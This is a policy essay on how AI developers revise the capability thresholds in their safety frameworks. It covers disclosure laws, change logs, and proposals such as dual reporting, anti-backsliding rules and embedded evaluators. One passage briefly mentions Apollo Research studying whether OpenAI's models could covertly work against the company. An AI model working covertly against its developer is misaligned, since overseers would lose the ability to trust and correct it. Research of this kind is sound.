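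Anthropic also provided no marked-up comparisons for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. This is understandable for 2.0 and 3.0, which were complete rewrites, because a comparison would have been nearly all markup. But a comparison would have helped most for version 2.1. It would have been short and easy to read, and it would have shown the deleted promise about the next level's tests.

Google DeepMind announced version 3.1 of its framework by adding a few lines to its post from the previous September. Flynn and colleagues explained there that the new tracked levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner, but they didn't mention that the company could now respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold.

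### What the law requires a developer to explain

Until 2026, developers could decide whether to explain a change. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set and assess their capability thresholds, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

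New York's RAISE Act copies California's rule on modifications almost word for word. Unlike California's law, the final version (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) requires developers to describe their thresholds "in detail". It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that could require developers to send it their frameworks. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

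The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to meet them. The experts who led the drafting call the Code a "voluntary tool" in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Companies that sign it agree to include a change log with any update to their framework.

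| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Commission enforcement of the AI Act's rules from 2 August 2026 |
| Changes covered | "Material" ones, undefined | "Material" ones, undefined | Any update |
| Required explanation | A justification | A justification | How and why the framework changed, with a version number and date |
| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | Log included in the update, which the AI Office can see within five business days of its confirmation |
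| Recipient | The public | The public, and possibly the new office | The EU's AI Office, without redactions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | None under the Code itself, but fines under the AI Act |

In California, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York also relies on its attorney general and gives private citizens no right to sue. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. From August 2026 it can also request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But the fines are for breaking the Act, and a company can show that it complies without following the Code.

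The American duties let the developer make the first decision about whether a change is material. California's law doesn't define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). The term surely covers doubling a numerical threshold but not fixing a typo. Cases like Anthropic's April 2026 update, which the company called both minor and partly substantive, are harder to classify. If the developer decides that a change is immaterial, there may be no justification for anyone to examine.

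The deadline can also fall after the release that readers want to influence. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 two weeks after it changed the novel weapons threshold. A developer that did only the legal minimum could have changed its threshold on 26 May, released the model on 9 June and published its reasons on 25 June. Anthropic's own rule is stricter and requires it to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect.

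Neither state specifies what a justification must contain. A developer doesn't have to show the old wording, cite evidence or name the models affected, so a single vague sentence might be enough. The developer may also redact trade secrets or information whose release would endanger the public, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

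Both states do prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A developer that presented a large loosening as a clarification could therefore violate these laws, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

The penalties are small for these companies, since even the smallest one that California's rule covers takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. A more basic limitation is that a developer can comply by changing its framework. A developer that releases a model in breach of its own threshold has broken the law, but one that first raises the threshold and then explains why probably hasn't. This gives a developer with an awkward result another reason to edit its framework.

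The EU Code goes further by requiring a signatory to keep its framework "at least state-of-the-art" when updating it, so a good explanation may not be enough to defend a threshold much weaker than its rivals'. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far.

Those estimates could help the AI Office spot changes with suspicious timing. Suppose a developer tells the office in March that it expects to reach its next tier in the autumn, then raises that tier's threshold in September. The office would have the company's own forecast, which outsiders usually lack. It could use the forecast to decide which changes to ask about first, though the forecast would not prove anything about motive.

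### Which document the duty covers

In addition to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which it designates as its framework under California's law. This document is also the public summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code, so the AI Office may receive a fuller explanation of a change than the public does.

In the Frontier Governance Framework, the newer of its two documents, OpenAI promises to publish a change log with a justification within 30 days of a material update. It also promises to present the update to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. These promises don't cover the Preparedness Framework, so how useful they are for a particular threshold depends on whether OpenAI wrote that threshold into both documents.

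| Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|
| High and Critical in cybersecurity | Tiers 2 and 3, in very similar words |
| High and Critical in biology and chemistry | Tiers 2 and 3, in very similar words |
| High and Critical in self-improvement, including a fivefold speedup of AI progress | Tiers for "loss of control" with different wording and no such figure |
| A halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt, though OpenAI may approve further development if the remaining risk is acceptable |
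| No persuasion category since 2025 | Harmful manipulation, without defined tiers |

If OpenAI raised its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in both the Preparedness Framework and the legal document, it would have to justify the change publicly. If it changed only the Preparedness Framework, the legal document would still bind it to the old wording, and anyone could point out the mismatch. But the law probably wouldn't require OpenAI to explain removing the fivefold speedup or the duty to halt development, because neither is in the legal document.

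The law arguably covers both documents. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the Preparedness Framework well. OpenAI also says that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and it refers readers of the newer one to an appendix of the older one for details of how it decides on releases.

But the narrower reading seems to me to fit the text better, so the safest conclusion is that the duty to justify changes applies to the document a developer publishes to comply with the law.

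The law requires a developer to publish "a" framework, and OpenAI has said which document is its framework. The law covers a voluntary threshold only if the developer repeats it or relies on it in that document.

Anthropic similarly says that its Responsible Scaling Policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", but that it handles statutory definitions such as California's in "separate compliance frameworks". A change to one of the policy's thresholds would therefore need a legal justification only if the compliance framework repeats or incorporates that threshold. Anthropic has promised to log changes to the policy anyway, but it could withdraw that promise like any other.

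A developer can keep separate legal and voluntary documents without being evasive. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. In California law, the term covers certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A single document would have to switch between the two meanings. The legal document can also be the broader one, as OpenAI's is on manipulation. Still, having two documents gives a developer a reason to put its most demanding promises in the voluntary one, where it can change them more freely.

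The ban on misleading statements covers both documents, because it applies to anything a developer says about its management of catastrophic risk. A developer might not have to explain a change to its voluntary thresholds, but it can't lawfully give a misleading explanation.

### Who compares the versions

Outsiders such as Stein-Perlman and Zhu have found many of the changes that companies didn't announce. METR (2025) has drafted a sample framework, based on the EU Code, to help developers write their own. Its section on updates covers what prompts a reassessment, what the reassessment contains and the change log. If developers adopted a common layout like this, outsiders could compare their changes much more easily.

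The Midas Project, which made the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, also watches companies' websites for edits. In March 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website several voluntary commitments it had made with the Biden administration in 2023. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them. The edit didn't touch the Responsible Scaling Policy, so even a complete log of changes to that policy would not have included it. A company should also explain such edits when it makes them, because a deletion can mean that it has dropped a commitment or only that it has reorganized a web page.

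Trackers can compare only what companies publish, so they miss any reinterpretation or change of test that a company doesn't report.

### Why a fuller log can look worse

Anthropic has published six new versions of its policy since April 2025, when OpenAI released version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI appears to have published no new version since then. Counting versions understates OpenAI's changes, however, because it leaves out the Critical safeguards and new review practices that OpenAI described in blog posts.

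Zhu's figures give a rough idea of how large this visibility bias could be. Suppose three developers each make 100 changes to existing commitments, 75 that weaken a commitment and 25 that strengthen one. The first developer logs every change. The second clearly identifies 30 percent of the weakenings and 48 percent of the strengthenings, the rates Zhu found. The third publishes no log.

| Developer | Weakenings a log reader sees | Strengthenings a log reader sees |
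|---|---|---|
| Logs everything | 75 | 25 |
| Logs at the rates Zhu found | About 22 | 12 |
| Logs nothing | 0 | 0 |

All three behaved identically, but the first appears to have weakened its commitments more than three times as often as the second. The second also looks more balanced than it was, because weakenings make up 75 percent of the changes it made but only about 65 percent of those in its log.

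This bias can discourage openness. A company that gets most of its criticism from its own log could write vaguer entries, or leave the text alone and interpret it differently. Being open doesn't make a change principled, though. Anthropic's side-by-side wordings of the novel weapons threshold made the finding on Mythos 5 easier to criticize. The criticism is still fair, even though a more secretive company might have avoided it.

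A fairer comparison would use the full texts from the same period, along with any announcements that changed what the companies do. It would not assume that a company without a change log had made no changes. The new laws should make this comparison easier by requiring every large developer to publish its material modifications, but a developer can still leave out a change it considers immaterial and appear to have changed nothing.

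## Proposals for constraining revision

A developer can fully explain why it loosened a threshold and still benefit from loosening it, because disclosure doesn't delay the release. Several proposals would instead make thresholds harder to loosen. They address what economists call time inconsistency, in which the best rule to announce in advance is no longer attractive when it's time to follow it.

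### Why a sincere promise can fail

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in their 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government would rather nobody built on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defenses. But if people build houses there anyway, defending them becomes worthwhile, and people who expect this will build. The government may have meant what it said, but its best choice changes once the houses exist.

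A developer that promises to hold back a dangerous model is in a similar position. Before the model exists, the promise requires little of the developer and may bring trust, recruits and lighter regulation. Once the model is ready, the developer has already had most of those benefits, and keeping the promise means delaying the release. Breaking the promise does have drawbacks. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite made future trust and coordination harder, both with the company and between developers and governments. But the developer may decide that avoiding the delay matters more.

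Karnofsky wrote that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic's policy was "binding ourselves to the mast", although the company could always revise it. The phrase refers to Odysseus, whose sailors tied him to the mast before their ship passed the Sirens, leaving him unable to free himself.

Kydland and Prescott wanted institutions that made rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress could set economic rules that took effect only after two years. A developer could similarly require a procedure that takes time and effort before loosening any threshold.

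Suppose a justified correction is worth 10 to the developer, and a convenient loosening, which only brings a release forward by a few weeks, is worth 4. If the procedure imposes a burden of 5 each time, the developer will propose only the justified correction, and nobody else has to guess its motives. If a more valuable model is waiting and the convenient loosening is worth 12, the developer will propose that too, as the last column of the table shows.

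| Procedure | Gain from a justified correction worth 10 | Gain from a convenient loosening worth 4 | Gain from a convenient loosening worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 5 | 5 | −1 | 7 |
| Costs 13 | −3 | −9 | −1 |
| Costs 5, and a panel approves 90% of justified changes and 30% of convenient ones | 4 | −3.8 | −1.4 |

With a penalty of 5, the procedure no longer stops the convenient change. A penalty of 13 stops it but also stops the justified correction. A flat penalty lets through whichever revisions the developer wants enough, and a developer may want an unjustified revision very badly.

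A good procedure must therefore obstruct unjustified revisions more than justified ones. The panel in the last row makes many mistakes but still deters convenient changes worth up to about 16.7.

### Old wording for models already in training

Mowshowitz's view of thresholds suggests applying loosened wording only to later models, which would reduce the value of a convenient change. This resembles Kydland and Prescott's delay. Suppose 9 of the 12 units in the example come from releasing the waiting model. If the new wording can't help that model, the convenient change is worth only 3 units, and the developer won't give up 5 units for it. A justified correction also loses some value, because the developer has to delay one model for no good reason, but it keeps the rest.

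A developer could get around this rule by loosening the threshold just before it starts testing, or by canceling the pending model and releasing a near copy as its successor. To prevent that, the rule could cover every model whose training began before the developer announced the change, and any model built from one of them.

Anthropic's policy has no such rule. Such a rule would have required the company to judge Claude Mythos 5 by the old threshold for novel weapons, because it released the model only two weeks after changing the wording. The duties in the old policy would also have applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was already using internally when version 3.0 took effect.

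### Results under both wordings

Dual reporting, which means giving results under both the old and new thresholds, is less demanding. It comes from other fields, including medicine, where reanalyses such as the one of Study 329 show how a drug performed under the trial's original plan. Under international accounting standards, a company that changes an accounting policy generally has to restate earlier figures so that investors can compare them with the new ones.

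If the old and new wordings of a threshold give the same result, reporting both takes the developer only a few sentences. If they give different results, readers learn that the revision changed the result, so the developer is embarrassed mainly by the revisions that most need explaining.

A developer could avoid a comparison with the old threshold by dropping the test that the threshold relied on, or by saying that the old wording was too vague to apply. The developer should then have to say that it can't rule out a crossing under the old wording.

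Anthropic already does something similar in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), which keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. In February, for example, Anthropic aimed to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined, with a focus on chemical and biological weapons. It marked the goal complete in October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. Because the original wording is still there, readers can see that the goal also included chemical weapons and ask why the reported comparison did not, though there may be a good reason.

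### Comments before the change takes effect

US federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones before making it final. A developer could borrow this "notice and comment" procedure by publishing any looser threshold 30 days before it takes effect. The developer should still be able to tighten a threshold immediately.

Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so public comments tend to come afterward. In 2026, readers noticed that doubling the rate of progress could mean two different things in version 3.0, and Anthropic clarified the meaning five weeks later. With a comment period, readers could have caught the ambiguity before the policy took effect.

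Agencies take comments seriously partly because a court can strike down a rule if they ignore an important objection. A developer doesn't face that risk, so it could collect comments and change nothing. Unless someone outside the company can overturn its decision, comments are more useful for catching mistakes than for stopping a developer that has already decided.

### Conditions written in advance

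A developer can also state in advance what would justify a looser threshold, as the designers of adaptive clinical trials do. Some safety frameworks already include simple conditions of this kind. Magic's, for example, allows a higher threshold if public evidence supports one.

Magic's condition leaves a lot of room for judgment. Under a stricter one, the developer might commit to reconsidering a laboratory threshold if two independent trials find an uplift below a stated figure. Each trial would have to meet a stated minimum size and use models at least as strong as the developer's own. The developer would then have much less freedom to choose convenient evidence after seeing its model's scores.

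A developer that sets conditions in advance for changing a threshold can write vague ones, such as "if our understanding improves", or decide for itself that it has met them. It also can't foresee every good reason for a change. Changes that meet a precise condition could go through quickly, and the rest could go through a slower procedure.

### A higher bar for loosening

The US Clean Water Act has a detailed version of the higher bar that Mowshowitz wants. Factories and sewage plants need permits that limit what they discharge into rivers. Under an "anti-backsliding" rule that Congress added in 1987, regulators renewing a permit generally can't loosen its limits.

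One of the law's exceptions covers new information that would have justified a looser limit when the regulator issued the old permit. Revised test methods don't count as new information. Even when an exception applies, the new limit must still meet national standards and protect water quality.

A developer could likewise ask whether new evidence would have justified a looser threshold on the day it wrote the original. A study showing that a certain laboratory step is harder than people thought could justify the change, but a rival's recent release or an approaching deadline would not. The exclusion of test methods would also be useful, because a developer could still replace a saturated test but couldn't cite the new test as a reason to loosen the threshold.

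Another exception would be riskier to copy. If a plant has installed the required equipment and run it properly but still can't meet its limit, the regulator may set the new limit at the level the plant achieved. Anthropic made a related argument in February 2026, when it dropped duties partly because it might not be able to meet them alone. But Anthropic dropped them before a model had triggered them, whereas the plant has to install the equipment and try to meet its limit first.

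Under the Act, a regulator decides whether an exception applies. If a developer makes that decision about its own threshold, it can call a loosening a correction, or avoid the stricter standard altogether by calling it a clarification. The label matters less if the rule covers any change that means some test result no longer triggers a duty it once did. The developer should also apply the rule clause by clause, because a single update can combine a new threshold with a weaker version of an old one.

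### Who has to agree

Anthropic writes in its policy that its safety recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties oversaw all the leading developers and decided whether their safety arguments were adequate. Third parties with that authority could also approve changes to thresholds.

At present, Anthropic's CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The trust can advise on a new threshold but has no power under the policy to block one. Anthropic's change log doesn't include the trust's advice on any revision.

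The trust has more power over Risk Reports. It can request an outside review, and it has to approve the reviewers and any report that relies heavily on the risks other developers already pose. As of the August report, it hadn't requested a review, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least request one next time. Anthropic could give the trust a similar right to approve or reject any loosening of a threshold, and publish its reasons.

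Even an independent body can fail if the developer picks its members or controls what they see. There may also be too few suitable outside reviewers. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could help by committing to work with independent reviewers, because new organizations would then know there was demand for their services.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every leading developer engage a qualified evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. This would help outsiders judge the results. But an evaluator that takes a threshold's current wording as given could approve a result that depends entirely on a recent loosening of that threshold.

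### Checking whether the developer followed its rules

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has kept the main procedural commitments in its policy. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so an unjustified loosening of a threshold could pass if the right people proposed and approved it, the board consulted the trust, and Anthropic published the change on time.

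Anthropic promises to record the differences between versions in its change log, and a strict reviewer could still reasonably conclude that the brief entry on the novel weapons threshold doesn't do this.

A developer can get around a compliance review by rewriting the rules it has broken, as Anthropic did with some of its missed requirements in 2024. The reviewer should therefore apply the rules that were in force when the developer acted and list any that the developer loosened after breaking them.

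Anthropic's rules on outside review of Risk Reports are also unclear in a way that mattered in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its automated research threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company wasn't certain.

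The finding counts in Anthropic's favor because it came under the July wording, which is harder to meet than the previous wording. But unless the trust requests an outside review, the policy's section on reviews requires one only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If the company as a whole has met the threshold but no single model has, Anthropic could argue that this requirement doesn't yet apply. Under its plan for the threshold, however, Risk Reports on the planned safety projects will be subject to outside review.

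METR had already reviewed the unredacted research section of Anthropic's August report and thought the public version understated how much AI progress was accelerating. METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling in the threshold. Readers of the public report couldn't have done this calculation. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it hadn't. Readers also can't properly check the November finding, because Anthropic redacted the forecasts for future models in a broader METR assessment.

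### What embedded evaluators may see

In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. The company also promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, *Fortune*). These "embedded evaluators" would work inside the company, with desks, badges, company computers and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could also publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control.

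With that access, evaluators could read drafts of a new threshold, see when somebody first proposed it, and ask whether the people who approved it knew how the next model had scored. Outsiders usually can't find this out.

It is unclear whether evaluators will be allowed to judge changes to a company's commitments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes their job as checking that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess models and how the company trains them. If Anthropic loosened a threshold and then followed the new wording, an evaluator who could only check compliance would have nothing to report.

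Evaluators' right to publish is also disputed. In *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, Reuters cited two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms.

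Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator with such business may be reluctant to report that a client moved a threshold to suit a release.

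METR's November work at Anthropic was separate from this program, according to a company co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

OpenAI made a similar pledge and signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but says they fall well short of employee-level access. They are short pilots that limit whom the evaluators can talk to, and none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. One of the four organizations, Transluce, hopes to carry out a project in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models. This is the closest any of the projects comes to a study of thresholds.

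Apollo Research is studying whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. Under their agreement, Apollo needs formal confirmation from OpenAI, or independent evidence, before it can publish what employees tell it, but it can say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. That provision is worth copying for reviews of revised thresholds, where it would let an evaluator report that a company wouldn't say who had seen the scores.

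### Whether stricter procedures lead to laxer thresholds

The main objection to all these proposals is that developers who expect to be stuck with a threshold may make it vague, or set it so high that no model will reach it for years.

Suppose a strict threshold earns a developer 5 in trust but has a 30 percent chance of being mistaken, and keeping a mistaken threshold loses the developer 20. If the developer can never loosen it, the expected loss is 6 and the developer is better off writing a lax one. Now suppose the developer can try to correct a mistake through the procedure with the panel, which involves a loss of 5 and approves 90 percent of justified corrections. The expected loss from a mistake, counting the 10 percent of justified corrections that the panel rejects, falls to 2.1, and the strict threshold is worth writing. If the panel rejected half of justified corrections, the expected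 loss would be 4.5 and the strict threshold would barely be worth writing.

The objection is therefore strong against a ban on loosening but much weaker against a procedure that good corrections usually pass. Many thresholds are also vague already. Anthropic's board could loosen its policy whenever it liked, and the company still used phrases such as "significantly help". So easy revision doesn't guarantee clear thresholds, though harder revision could make them even vaguer.

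To reduce this danger, developers could label a threshold as provisional when it is mostly a guess, set a review date, and allow one correction through a less demanding procedure. They could also attach light duties to lower warning levels, so that they lose little by drafting those levels strictly. To discourage vague wording, outside reviewers could apply the stricter reasonable reading of an unclear threshold until the developer clarifies it through the full procedure.

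Developers may also respond to strict procedures for revising a threshold's text by changing their interpretations or tests instead. Williams and Freund note that burdensome duties already gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. If a procedure covered only the wording, developers would make more of the decision out of outsiders' view. The procedure should also cover any new interpretation or test that would change the result for a model the developer has already assessed. Routine improvements to tests could go ahead without it.

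The developer could also repeal the procedure. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, so the policy depends mainly on trust. A company could make repeal less useful by signing a contract, enforceable by an outside body, under which any weakening of the procedure takes effect only after a year. If the delay were written only into the company's own policy, the company could repeal the delay and the procedure on the same day.
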